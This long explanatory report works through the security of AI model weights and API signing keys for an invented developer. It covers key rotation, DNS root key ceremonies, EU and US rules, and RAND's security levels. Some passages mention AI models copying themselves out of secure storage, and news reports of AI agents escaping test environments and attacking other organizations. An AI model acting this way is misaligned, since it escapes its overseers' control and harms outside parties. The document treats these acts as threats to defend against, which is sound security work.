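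Quillmere's policy might limit each API signing key to 120 days of signing and require two people to approve every replacement. The practice statement would name the HSM commands, the program that publishes the new public key, the waiting times, the engineer on duty and where the logs go. If Quillmere bought a different HSM, the security team would rewrite the practice statement but not the policy. Raising the limit to a year would require changing the policy, which senior management must approve.

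The practice statement belongs between the policy and the lifecycle record described earlier. Without it, an auditor who reads in a log that staff waited six hours before switching keys can't tell whether six hours was the required wait.

### Replacing key 07 with key 08

Key 07 began signing on November 24, 2026, so it has to stop signing by March 24, 2027. At the review on February 20, the custodian sets the dates for the key's replacement.

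The new key can't simply start signing as soon as it exists. To avoid fetching the list of trusted public keys for every request, each API server keeps a temporary copy, or cache. A server with an old copy would reject a token signed with key 08, however genuine. Removing key 07 too early would cause the opposite problem, since customers would still hold valid tokens signed with it. Both public keys therefore have to be on the list for a while, and five delays determine how long. The figures are invented:

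- P, the time for a new list to reach every place from which servers fetch it: 10 minutes
- C, the longest time a server keeps its cached copy: 6 hours
- R, the time it takes to switch all the identity servers to the new key: 15 minutes
- L, the lifetime of a token: 1 hour
- S, the difference between clocks that the API tolerates: 5 minutes

In the worst case, a server fetches the old list just before the new one reaches it and keeps that copy for the full cache time. Key 08 can safely start signing only after

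P + C = 10 min + 6 h = 6 h 10 min

Once the switch begins, the last identity server may issue tokens with key 07 for another R. The last of those expires L later, and a server with a slow clock accepts it for S longer:

R + L + S = 15 min + 1 h + 5 min = 1 h 20 min

The shortest safe overlap is the sum of the two:

P + C + R + L + S = 7 h 30 min

The cache accounts for most of that time. Many servers also fetch the list again when they see a token signed with an unfamiliar key, which shortens the first wait if every server does it reliably. The calculated figure of seven and a half hours assumes that every server obeys the cache limit. Quillmere allows eight days so that engineers have time to find any server that doesn't.

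| Date in 2027 (UTC) | Step | State of the keys |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 10:00 | With dual authorization, HSM A generates key 08 and sends an encrypted copy to HSM B; staff check a test signature | 08 pre-activation |
| March 2, 10:00 | The custodian and a second person add public key 08 to the trusted list | 08 still pre-activation |
| March 2, 16:10 | Earliest safe time for the switch | |
| March 9, 10:00–10:15 | The identity servers switch to key 08 | 08 active; 07 active but idle |
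| March 9, 11:20 | The last token signed with key 07 has expired everywhere | |
| March 10, 10:00 | Two people remove public key 07 from the trusted list | Public key 07 deactivated |
| March 10, 10:30 | Staff zeroize private key 07 in both HSMs and destroy the offline backup | Private key 07 destroyed |

Quillmere could have destroyed private key 07 at 10:15 on March 9, but it waits a day in case key 08 fails and the identity servers have to switch back. During that day the record lists key 07 as active, because a deactivated key may not return to signing. If the servers switch back, key 07 will sign new tokens and the wait of 1 hour 20 minutes will start again.

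The log should contain the time of each step, the names of the approvers, the hashes of both public keys and the HSMs' confirmation that zeroization is complete. Quillmere also keeps a copy of public key 07 outside the trusted list so an investigator can still check signatures on old tokens.

### Revoking a stolen key

Suppose that at 14:00 on April 20, an engineer finds that the API has accepted tokens that the identity service has no record of issuing, which suggests that someone else may have key 08.

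Suspending the key while staff investigate doesn't help much here. A recipient may, at its own risk, accept signatures made before the suspension, but whoever holds the key can backdate a forged token and sign it. The API can't tell old tokens from backdated ones unless it looks up each token in the identity service's records. Quillmere could build such a lookup as an emergency measure, provided every genuine token carries a unique number and the service logs it. Otherwise it has to reject everything that key 08 signed.

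At 14:20 two people remove public key 08 from the list. If they do nothing else, servers with cached copies will keep accepting forged tokens for up to P + C, until 20:30. Servers fetch the list again when they see an unfamiliar key, but key 08 is already in their cached copies, so it doesn't trigger a fetch. The company needs a command, tested beforehand, that makes every server discard its copy at once. A shorter cache lifetime would also reduce the delay, but it would make the API depend more on the service that distributes the list.

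Quillmere also needs a replacement key. If it generates key 09 only after the theft, some servers will reject tokens signed with it until they have the new list. A standby key avoids this because its public half is already in every cache, and the identity service can start using it before anyone removes key 08. The standby key should be in a different HSM under different credentials, or the intruder may have taken both.

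Customers will still notice the revocation. If 600,000 tokens are valid at any time and each lasts an hour, the identity service normally issues about 10,000 a minute. After the revocation, every program needs a new token at once. If they all request one within two minutes, that is 300,000 a minute, or 30 times the usual load, and the identity service may fail just as the API recovers. Programs that can't request a new token stop until somebody restarts them, and long jobs may lose their work. Partners who keep their own copy of Quillmere's public key will accept forged tokens until they update it.

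Staff mark key 08 as "compromised" in the record, with the time of discovery and the earliest forged token. They should save the HSM's logs before erasing anything. They also need to find out whether the intruder copied the key or is still requesting signatures through an identity server. If the intruder can still request signatures, key 09 is no safer than key 08.

### The DNS root key

The best public documentation of a signing key comes from outside AI, in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, can detect forgeries. The documented key is the root key signing key (KSK), where the chain of signatures ends. Resolvers around the world hold its public half, and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages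 the private half through its IANA functions.

Staff use the KSK about four times a year, at the ceremonies listed in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. At a typical ceremony, they sign the working keys that will sign the root zone for the next three months. They follow a written script on camera. Activating an HSM requires smart cards from three of the seven community representatives assigned to the site, who come from outside ICANN. IANA publishes the annotated script, the recording and the logs, so anyone can compare the plan with what happened. The public agendas for the April and August 2026 ceremonies each included destroying two HSMs. IANA (2026) also reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, for the period to November 30, 2025.

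The replacement of the KSK follows the same steps as Quillmere's, at a very different speed.

| Step | DNS root key | Quillmere |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the new key | April 26, 2024 | March 1, 2027 |
| Copy it to a second HSM or site | July 17, 2024 | March 1, 2027 |
| Publish the public key | January 11, 2025 | March 2, 2027 |
| Start signing with it | October 11, 2026 | March 9, 2027 |
| Withdraw the old public key | January 11, 2027 (planned) | March 10, 2027 |
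| Destroy the old private key | April 29, 2027 (planned) | March 10, 2027 |

Resolvers that update automatically accept a new root key only after 30 days or the cache time of the first key list containing it, whichever is longer, according to the rule quoted in APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026). By that rule, the new key, KSK-2024, was ready on February 10, 2025. ICANN waited another 20 months before switching to it, because it doesn't control the resolvers and can't see all of them. In July 2026 ICANN put adoption at more than 95 percent of reporting resolvers, a figure that excludes those that don't report. ICANN also has to keep the old private key for a while after the switch, because the notice revoking a root key must be signed with that same key.

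The switch took place as scheduled at 14:00 UTC on October 11, 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry. The notice also relays ICANN's announcement four days later that the change had gone to plan, although ICANN was still assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, describes an independent check that queried the root zone and found the key list signed with the new key. Google's public resolver was still returning the older list from its cache.

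Domain Brief found no major disruption but two smaller problems. An administrator reported that some mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so messages piled up. A user of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key.

This was only the second replacement since 2010. ICANN planned the first for October 2017 but postponed it for a year to check that resolvers had the new key, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC root KSK rollover restarted*. The pandemic delayed the second because representatives couldn't travel to ceremonies. Staff then generated a key in 2023 but had to abandon it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their supported life, according to ICANN's slides for NOG.fi. Both earlier keys signed for about eight years instead of the intended five, so good ceremonies and clean audits evidently don't ensure that keys are replaced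 on schedule.

### What an AI developer could copy

A ceremony for every API signing key would be too slow, but using two levels of keys would work well here too. Quillmere could keep a *list key* in an offline HSM and use it only to sign the API's list of trusted public keys. API servers would reject any list without that signature, so someone who broke into the distribution service could not add a key. A few times a year, several people would meet, follow a script and sign the lists for the coming months. They would also sign a list that leaves out the current key, for use if somebody steals it. Software would handle the daily work with the keys on the list. A similar ceremony would suit the key-encryption keys that protect the weights.

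A developer can use scripts, several key holders, recordings and dated destruction plans without publishing any of them. Publishing them is riskier, since a recording may show an intruder the layout of the room and whom to bribe. ICANN accepts that risk because the whole internet relies on its key and has no other reason to trust it. A developer could instead show the recordings to an auditor and publish the auditor's findings. This is weaker evidence, because customers would have to trust the auditor's choice of what to report, but it is much better than a bare statement that the company "rotates keys regularly".

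Before the 2018 change, the internet community agreed on the level of failure at which ICANN would consider reversing it, and ICANN could report afterwards that the problems came nowhere near that level. Quillmere should likewise decide before March 9 what share of rejected tokens would make it return to key 07. Because of the key abandoned in 2023, a lifecycle record should also include the date when the maker stops supporting the HSM and whether the key can be moved to a newer HSM.

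### Whether frequent rotation is worth the outages

Engineers reasonably object to short cryptoperiods because each key replacement could break the service. The usual reply is that automation removes most of this risk. A rough calculation shows how much it would have to remove.

If a thief copies a key without anyone noticing, and is equally likely to do so on any day of its cryptoperiod, the thief can forge tokens for half the period on average. That is 18 months with a three-year key and two months with a 120-day key. The shorter period cuts exposure by a factor of about nine, but the company also has to replace keys about nine times as often. To keep the number of outages from rising, automation has to make each replacement about nine times less likely to fail. The benefit also disappears if the thief still has access and can copy the next key too.

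I'd expect automation to clear that bar for an API, where one company controls the identity service, the key list and the servers.

This is a judgment, because the root key is only indirect evidence for it. The two reported failures in October 2026 involved equipment that had not picked up the new key, while resolvers that update automatically appear to have handled the change well. Two replacements in 16 years, the latest with 21 months' notice, can't be used to estimate a failure rate for a company that replaces keys every few months.

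ICANN's *Review of the 2018 DNSSEC KSK Rollover* (2019) lists developing a plan that staff could reuse in an emergency as one of the original reasons for changing the key. A company that replaces its key three times a year practices most of the steps it will need after a theft, so it won't be running them for the first time with an intruder in the system.

Automation adds two risks. A fault in the program can break every server within minutes, and attackers have reason to target the program because it needs permission to generate keys and change which one signs. The overlap reduces the first risk because both keys are valid, so the identity service can sign one percent of tokens with the new key, watch for rejections and then increase the share. The signed list reduces the second because the program can choose only among keys that people have already approved.

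Barker warns that where staff still have to move keys by hand, frequent changes may increase the risk of exposure, and says fewer, well-controlled changes can be safer. This advice suits the list key, which Quillmere might replace every two or three years. It does not justify leaving an online signing key in place indefinitely. Microsoft did so after a manual rotation contributed to an outage in 2021, and intruders later used one of its old keys. Quillmere's practice statement should therefore name the person who restarts rotation after a failure and set a deadline for doing so.

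## What laws, codes and control catalogues require

Quillmere can set its own cryptoperiods because NIST's guideline doesn't bind private companies. It has less freedom in how it protects its weights if it offers Tern in the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", so most of the detail comes from a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission.

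The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the part relevant to model weights. It lists the security measures that companies commit to and the reports they must submit to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it in some other way. Samwald and colleagues note that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

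### Which models fall under the chapter

The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text. If Quillmere trained Tern's 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the total is

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵

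or three times the threshold. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Tern could become exempt on the day another company releases the weights of a more capable model. Since companies can disagree about which model is more capable, Quillmere should record which model it compared Tern with, on which tests and when. Quillmere may still want to protect an exempt Tern for commercial reasons.

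For every other model, the duty lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Withdrawing Tern from sale wouldn't end the duty, nor would deleting the main copy while a backup remains. The chapter's glossary doesn't define secure deletion, so in the "destruction" field of its record, Quillmere must describe the method and explain why it works.

### Naming the attacker

Under Measure 6.1, each signatory must set a *Security Goal* that specifies at least two kinds of attackers its protections should withstand.

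- *Non-state external threats* are groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure already but no access to the company.
- *Insider threats* include disgruntled employees, infiltrators and senior managers, and also AI models that try to copy themselves out. The definition extends to accidental leaks.

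The company must also include any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer that expects a model to be useful to foreign intelligence services must include them as well as the €1 million group. The company may state its security goal in its own words or use a scale such as RAND's Security Levels.

To meet this measure, Quillmere writes that it intends to protect Tern against the ten-person group, any single employee or administrator, and its own research agent. "We use industry-leading security" would not be enough, because it doesn't name an attacker. The access matrix conflicts with the goal of protecting against any single administrator, because one server administrator could read the weights in accelerator memory. Quillmere has to restrict that person's access or admit that it doesn't meet its goal.

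### Copies, encryption and access

Most of the measures for weights are in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3, which cover "unreleased model parameters". Quillmere has not published Tern's weights, so they count as unreleased even though customers use the model.

| Subject | Listed measure |
|---|---|
| Copies | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store weights |
| Copying | Access management on those devices, with an alert if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
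| Storage and transport | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module |
| Temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, into non-persistent memory |
| Use | Confidential computing, as appropriate |
| Buildings | Access for required staff only, and regular inspections |
| Authorization | Explicit approval of each person and program, multi-factor authentication, and a check at least every six months |
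| Software interfaces | A security review of software that can access the weights, and methods such as limits on the rate of output |
| Direct access | A limit on the number of people who have it |

**The registry** corresponds to the asset register described earlier, but it lists devices and locations instead of copies. If each of Quillmere's 60 server groups has two machines, the registry needs 120 entries for their drives, although these hold only 60 copies. A copy number beside each entry would keep readers from mistaking entries for copies.

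Samwald and colleagues don't mention checkpoints by name, but every checkpoint contains weights, so Quillmere's 24 checkpoint copies belong in the registry too. It is less certain that the optimizer data belongs there, but Quillmere is wise to register it with the rest of the checkpoint.

**Encryption.** If a weaker key encrypts the weights file's 256-bit key, the file is only as secure as the weaker key. Barker's guideline rates 2,048-bit RSA, a common way to encrypt other keys, at about 112 bits of security. RSA would need 15,360-bit keys to reach 256. The record should therefore give the strength of each key in the chain, including key-encryption key W-21.

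A Trusted Platform Module is a chip that protects keys for one computer. Quillmere keeps W-21 in an HSM, which can serve many computers and is usually the stronger choice for this job. This still departs from the literal wording of the listed measure, so the company should explain the difference in a sentence or two.

Working memory counts as non-persistent, but software can save its contents to a drive, for example in a crash dump that engineers use to look for the fault. On an inference server, the dump could contain readable weights, so Quillmere turns crash dumps off on those servers and notes the setting under "persistence".

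If access were checked only every six months, someone who changed jobs the day after a check could keep access for almost half a year. Quillmere therefore removes access whenever a person changes roles and uses the six-month check to find the cases it missed. Programs need approval for access just as people do, so the check also covers the inference service and the research agent. A useful entry lists the accounts before and after the check, the reason for keeping each account that remains, and the reviewer's name, because "Access reviewed, no issues" proves very little.

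### Using a different measure

Each item in these appendices has two parts, an objective and a measure that achieves it. For example, the registry is the measure for the objective "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters". A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must explain how the replacement does so in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market.

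Suppose two of Quillmere's data centers have accelerators that don't support confidential computing. Its justification might contain:

- **Objective:** prevent unauthorized access to the weights during use.
- **Reason for the change:** the accelerators lack the feature, and replacements arrive in September 2027.
- **Alternative:** servers run only approved software, nobody can log in to them remotely, and maintenance takes two people.
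- **Evidence:** the results of a test in which an outside team tried to read the weights with an administrator's account.
- **Remaining risk:** two administrators working together could still succeed.
- **Review:** when the new hardware arrives, or after any relevant incident.

Signatories only have to explain how the alternative achieves the objective. The other entries are worth adding because a reader needs to know what the company tested and what could still go wrong to judge that explanation. Even when a listed measure applies only "as appropriate", as this one does, a company that leaves it out should be able to show that it did so deliberately.

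The AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove details that would help an attacker. Companies must update the report when something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable and, for their most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions.

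### What the text leaves out

Under Measure 10.1, companies keep descriptions of a model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The chapter uses *safety mitigations* to mean measures such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It treats *security mitigations*, such as encryption and access control, as a separate category. The ten-year list doesn't include security mitigations or the registry of weights.

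A later paragraph partly fixes this by requiring companies to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". The glossary includes security among these mitigations. The AI Office can ask for that information, but the paragraph doesn't specify how long companies must keep it. Quillmere could delete Tern and, a week later, its registry without breaking any stated retention period. If a copy of Tern turned up on a criminal forum the following year, investigators would no longer have a list of the machines it might have come from.

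Quillmere also decides to keep registry entries, access reviews and destruction records for ten years after it deletes the last copy. Storing these records costs almost nothing compared with storing a terabyte of weights. The records can still help a thief while other models run on the same infrastructure, so the company restricts access to them.

The text does not mention API signing keys. The keys in Appendix 4.2 are those that encrypt weights. The commitment aims to limit risks from "unauthorised access", and the general measures include strong identity and access management, so a developer could hardly argue that signing keys don't matter. But the text has no rules for their storage, lifetime or destruction, and the developer has to take them from NIST's guideline or a control catalogue.

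### Reporting a theft within five days

Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Samwald and colleagues count the exfiltration of weights as such a breach, and define it as access to or transfer of "weights or associated assets" from secure storage, by an outsider or by the model itself. Companies must report on reasonable suspicion rather than wait for proof.

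If Quillmere learns on Monday, April 5, 2027, that someone has probably copied Tern, the dates are as follows:

| Date | What Quillmere owes |
|---|---|
| April 10 | An initial report with the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response so far |
| May 8, and every four weeks while the incident is unresolved | An update |
| July 31, if Quillmere resolves the incident on June 1 | A final report, including the root cause |
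| July 31, 2032 | Nothing further, but it must keep the final report's documentation until at least this date |

The first deadline falls on a Saturday, and the text makes no allowance for weekends, though some other deadlines in the chapter are in business days. Five days is enough to describe a theft if the company already has a list of which machines held the weights and who used them, but it is very little time to start making one. Samwald and colleagues allow for missing information, which the company must mark as missing. They also warn that evidence may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone notices an incident, and give this as the reason for keeping records beforehand.

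The theft of a signing key is harder to classify. It may well be a serious breach, but the duty to report depends on whether the model was involved. It was if the intruder sent thousands of requests to Tern, but not if they only read customers' account details. Quillmere decides in advance to treat any forged token as reportable. If the intruder read personal data, EU data protection law generally sets a separate 72-hour deadline.

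### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and seek fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher amount when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

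The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety and security, including how developers protect models against physical, human and AI-related risks, and the other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Some news reports have merged the two, suggesting that the Commission questioned 30 companies about security.

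The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On November 6 the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organizations, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe.

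Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overview and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If she is right, part of the problem is in the companies' own logs, and stricter reporting rules wouldn't fix that part.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

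The chapter sets out what a signatory must do, but it doesn't show whether the company has a registry or whether the registry is correct. A Model Report adds the company's own description of its security. A reply to a formal request is better evidence because the company risks a fine if it misleads the Commission. Somebody still has to compare the registry with the drives to find out whether it is correct.

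That takes staff, and the evaluation unit had 36 just before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs of the drafting groups had called for 100 in the Commission's AI safety unit. Even 100 people could not check every copy at a dozen developers, but they could pick twenty entries from a registry and ask to see the machines.

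### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Tern was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the compute threshold, so Quillmere could have duties under EU law without having these.

A developer above both limits must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the company chooses the measures. California's law treats modification the same way as theft, while the EU chapter's measures for weights mostly concern access and copying. The hash and "permitted modifications" fields in a lifecycle record would help a company show that nobody has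 altered its model.

EU and California rules differ most on incidents. In California, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company then has 15 days to tell the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger to life. If someone stole a copy of the weights but nobody had yet been hurt, the company would have to report the theft to the EU within five days, but not to California as a critical safety incident.

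SB 53 does not require a company to hire an outside auditor, but the company's framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess risks. If a company removes sensitive details from a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises little in its framework therefore faces less legal risk than one that promises a great deal and falls short.

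New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 counted the theft or accidental release of weights as an incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The state later amended the act to be closer to California's law but kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Many summaries describe the earlier version, so developers should work from the amended text. Developers that do business in Illinois should also check SB 315, including whether it requires them to have an outside audit and from what date.

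### Voluntary catalogues

Control catalogues are lists of security practices from which organizations choose. They fill some of the gaps in the laws, particularly on signing keys.

| Catalogue | Most useful for weights | Most useful for signing keys |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | Inventory of information assets with owners; access rights; deletion; logging | Rules for cryptography, including key management |
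| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Documentation of the resources behind an AI system; event logs | Little that is specific |
| NIST's AI control overlays (concept paper, 2025) | Selections from NIST's general security catalogue, adapted to AI, with a proposed set for AI developers | The general catalogue's control on generating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying keys |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft, 2025) | Security outcomes for AI systems, arranged by NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | The framework's general outcomes |
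| Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (2025) | A section on model security | A section on keys, from generation to destruction |

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified against it. They choose controls according to their own risks and write a *statement of applicability*, which gives a reason for each control they include or leave out. The inventory control doesn't specify how detailed the inventory must be. Quillmere could pass with the single line "Tern weights, owner: head of model security", without listing any of the 122 copies of the weights. The certificate covers only the part of the company within its stated scope, so a reader should check that the scope includes the training cluster.

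ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI management, including AI's effects on people. A certificate shows that a company has a system for making and reviewing decisions about AI, but it gives little information about who can copy a checkpoint.

NIST's two projects are aimed more directly at security. An *overlay* adapts controls from a general catalogue to one kind of system. Many of those controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. The one on cryptographic keys leaves blank the requirements for storage, access and destruction, which Quillmere could take from its practice statement for key 07. The catalogue also has a control for dual authorization. NIST has been issuing this AI material in drafts, so a record that cites it should include the draft's date.

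The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, whose first version has 243 controls in 18 areas. The matrix's section on keys builds on the association's older catalogue for cloud services, which has separate controls for activating, suspending, deactivating and destroying a key and for responding to its compromise. These correspond closely to the key states in the previous section, so a developer that already records those states has much of the documentation needed for these controls.

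A developer has to follow any of these catalogues only if a contract, a regulator or its own public promise requires it. The catalogues also overlap a good deal, so Quillmere keeps one set of records, with a column showing which requirement each entry meets. Separate registers for each catalogue would soon become inconsistent.

### Prescribing measures or objectives

The AI Act requires adequate protection but leaves developers to decide how to achieve it. The code of practice adds specific measures, which companies may replace with alternatives. Some critics have pushed the drafters to be more prescriptive, and others less.

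The best reason to prescribe specific security measures is that theft of weights can go unnoticed. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions and let the owner choose the filter, but it can't count undetected thefts. A developer with no known thefts may have excellent security or may not be looking. An inspector can at least check whether a registry exists and matches what is on the drives. Specific measures also make companies easier to compare, which matters to an office with a few dozen staff. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) also argues that turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards will probably push developers toward safer practices. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of what the EU expects and thought it might influence norms elsewhere as a minimum standard.

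Industry critics of the early drafts argued that detailed rules would lock in practices that change quickly and take staff away from more serious risks. The clause on Trusted Platform Modules supports their argument, since it names one type of chip where a hardware security module (HSM) may be better. Lists can also leave gaps. For example, a developer could follow every measure on weights and still keep its API signing key in a text file. A rule that simply required the developer to prevent unauthorized use of the model would cover both the signing key and new methods of attack.

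In a partial concession to critics, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out numerical performance indicators and sharpens the commitments on reporting instead. A few numbers remain in the final text, such as 256 bits, six months and five days.

The value of allowing alternative measures depends largely on whether the AI Office can judge a company's written justification for them. If it can, companies with unusual infrastructure can protect their weights better than the listed measures would require. Otherwise, companies can use the option to avoid security measures, because a confident explanation of weak security may look much like an honest explanation of strong security.

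Lawmakers would probably do better to prescribe records in detail and set only objectives for techniques. Chips and encryption methods change every few years, and a developer usually knows its own machines better than a legislator does. A list of copies, the name of the person who approved a transfer and the date of a deletion will be just as useful in ten years, and every developer can provide them. The EU chapter partly does the opposite, since it names a chip for storing keys but sets no retention period for the registry. Its chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first in July 2027. Adding the registry to the ten-year list and naming API signing keys would take about two sentences.

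## What threat analyses imply for access and export

The EU's code requires Quillmere to name the attackers it intends to withstand, such as a ten-person criminal group. The head of model security still needs rules for how many people may copy Tern and how fast data may leave a server. Threat analyses start with the attacker and derive such rules. The best known is RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its five Security Levels are one way to state a security goal under the EU's code.

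### How RAND built its scale

RAND combined published sources with interviews with 32 experts (31 by the count in its conclusion). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight in security and six in other senior posts. The rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry, former staff of AI companies and two experts on insider threats.

The researchers sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They also compiled 38 *attack vectors*, or ways of getting closer to a company's weights. They included a vector if they found a real case of it, if most experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Fifteen of the 38 work through buildings, suppliers or staff, so a record that covers only encryption and passwords leaves out a large part of the problem.

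Next, the experts rated each class of attacker's chance of succeeding with each vector, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Bribery, for example, scored 1 for amateurs and opportunistic hackers, 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for the best-resourced states. RAND generally placed a defense at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters, then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts.

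RAND describes these scores as a rough center of opinion rather than an average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND assumes the victim is an ordinary technology company with SL1 defenses, and counts an attack as a success if it brings the thief one step closer to the weights. A 4 for bribery therefore means an estimated 60 to 80 percent chance of getting one step closer, not of stealing the weights.

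RAND also has no breach rates for developers at SL2 or SL3, so the scale can't be used to estimate how much safer a company becomes by moving up a level. Such data would be hard to collect. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this claim, but it is a good reason for caution. The experts agreed fairly closely about weak attackers and much less about states, so SL1 and SL2 are the most reliable part of the scale.

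### Copies, people and interfaces at each level

| Level and attacker | Copies and location | People | Interfaces to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 | Mainly in a cloud provider's data centers | Relevant groups of staff | No special limits, but a log of access |
| SL2: professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Servers only, never laptops; untracked copies tolerated if they follow the rules | Up to the whole development team | Internal network or VPN, with a hardware login key |
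| SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations; staff can't add copies | 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | Only interfaces that make copying difficult |
| SL4: standard operations by leading state hackers | Setups physically separate from everything else | No one person or pair can enter without further approval; no third parties | Simple single-purpose hardware that limits the output rate |
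| SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or devices similar to HSMs | Nobody works alone | Rare, reviewed releases from the isolated network, at most 50 GB a month |

Documentation requirements change most between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, a developer may have unlisted copies if it blocks or regularly searches for copies that break the rules. The registry in the EU's code would not allow unlisted copies. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive, must approve any copying of the full weights and fix the number of copies in advance. Quillmere's limit of 122 copies of Tern could serve as that number, so the inference service wouldn't need a new approval each time it starts a server. But the access matrix lets the custodian act alone when copying the weights, so the custodian's C would have to become C2.

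The three figures for people at SL3 apply to different kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a limit on output. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Quillmere's matrix has a single letter, E, for running the model, which can't express these differences. The entry should also name the interface, and RAND suggests three kinds:

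- **A reviewed service.** The user sends text and receives text, or sends the inputs for a fine-tuning step. The security team checks that nobody can misuse the service to extract the weights. A function that returns one weight at a time would fail, because a program could call it 500 billion times.
- **Free code with limited output.** Researchers run whatever they like, but only a small amount of data can leave.
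- **An isolated room.** Researchers work without limits on machines that have no outside connection, and guards keep storage devices from coming in or going out.

For the second kind, RAND suggests allowing less than 1 percent of the size of the weights to leave per year. For Tern, that limit is 10 GB. One of RAND's examples allows 400 KB an hour, or 3.5 GB a year, which is within the limit. Another allows each researcher 1 GB a month and suggests a maximum of 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 GB would leave in a year, 60 times the limit. An intruder would need almost 21 years to take a 250 GB version of Tern through one account, but only five months through all 50. The record should therefore give the limit for all accounts together as well as for each one.

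### From a scale to a draft standard

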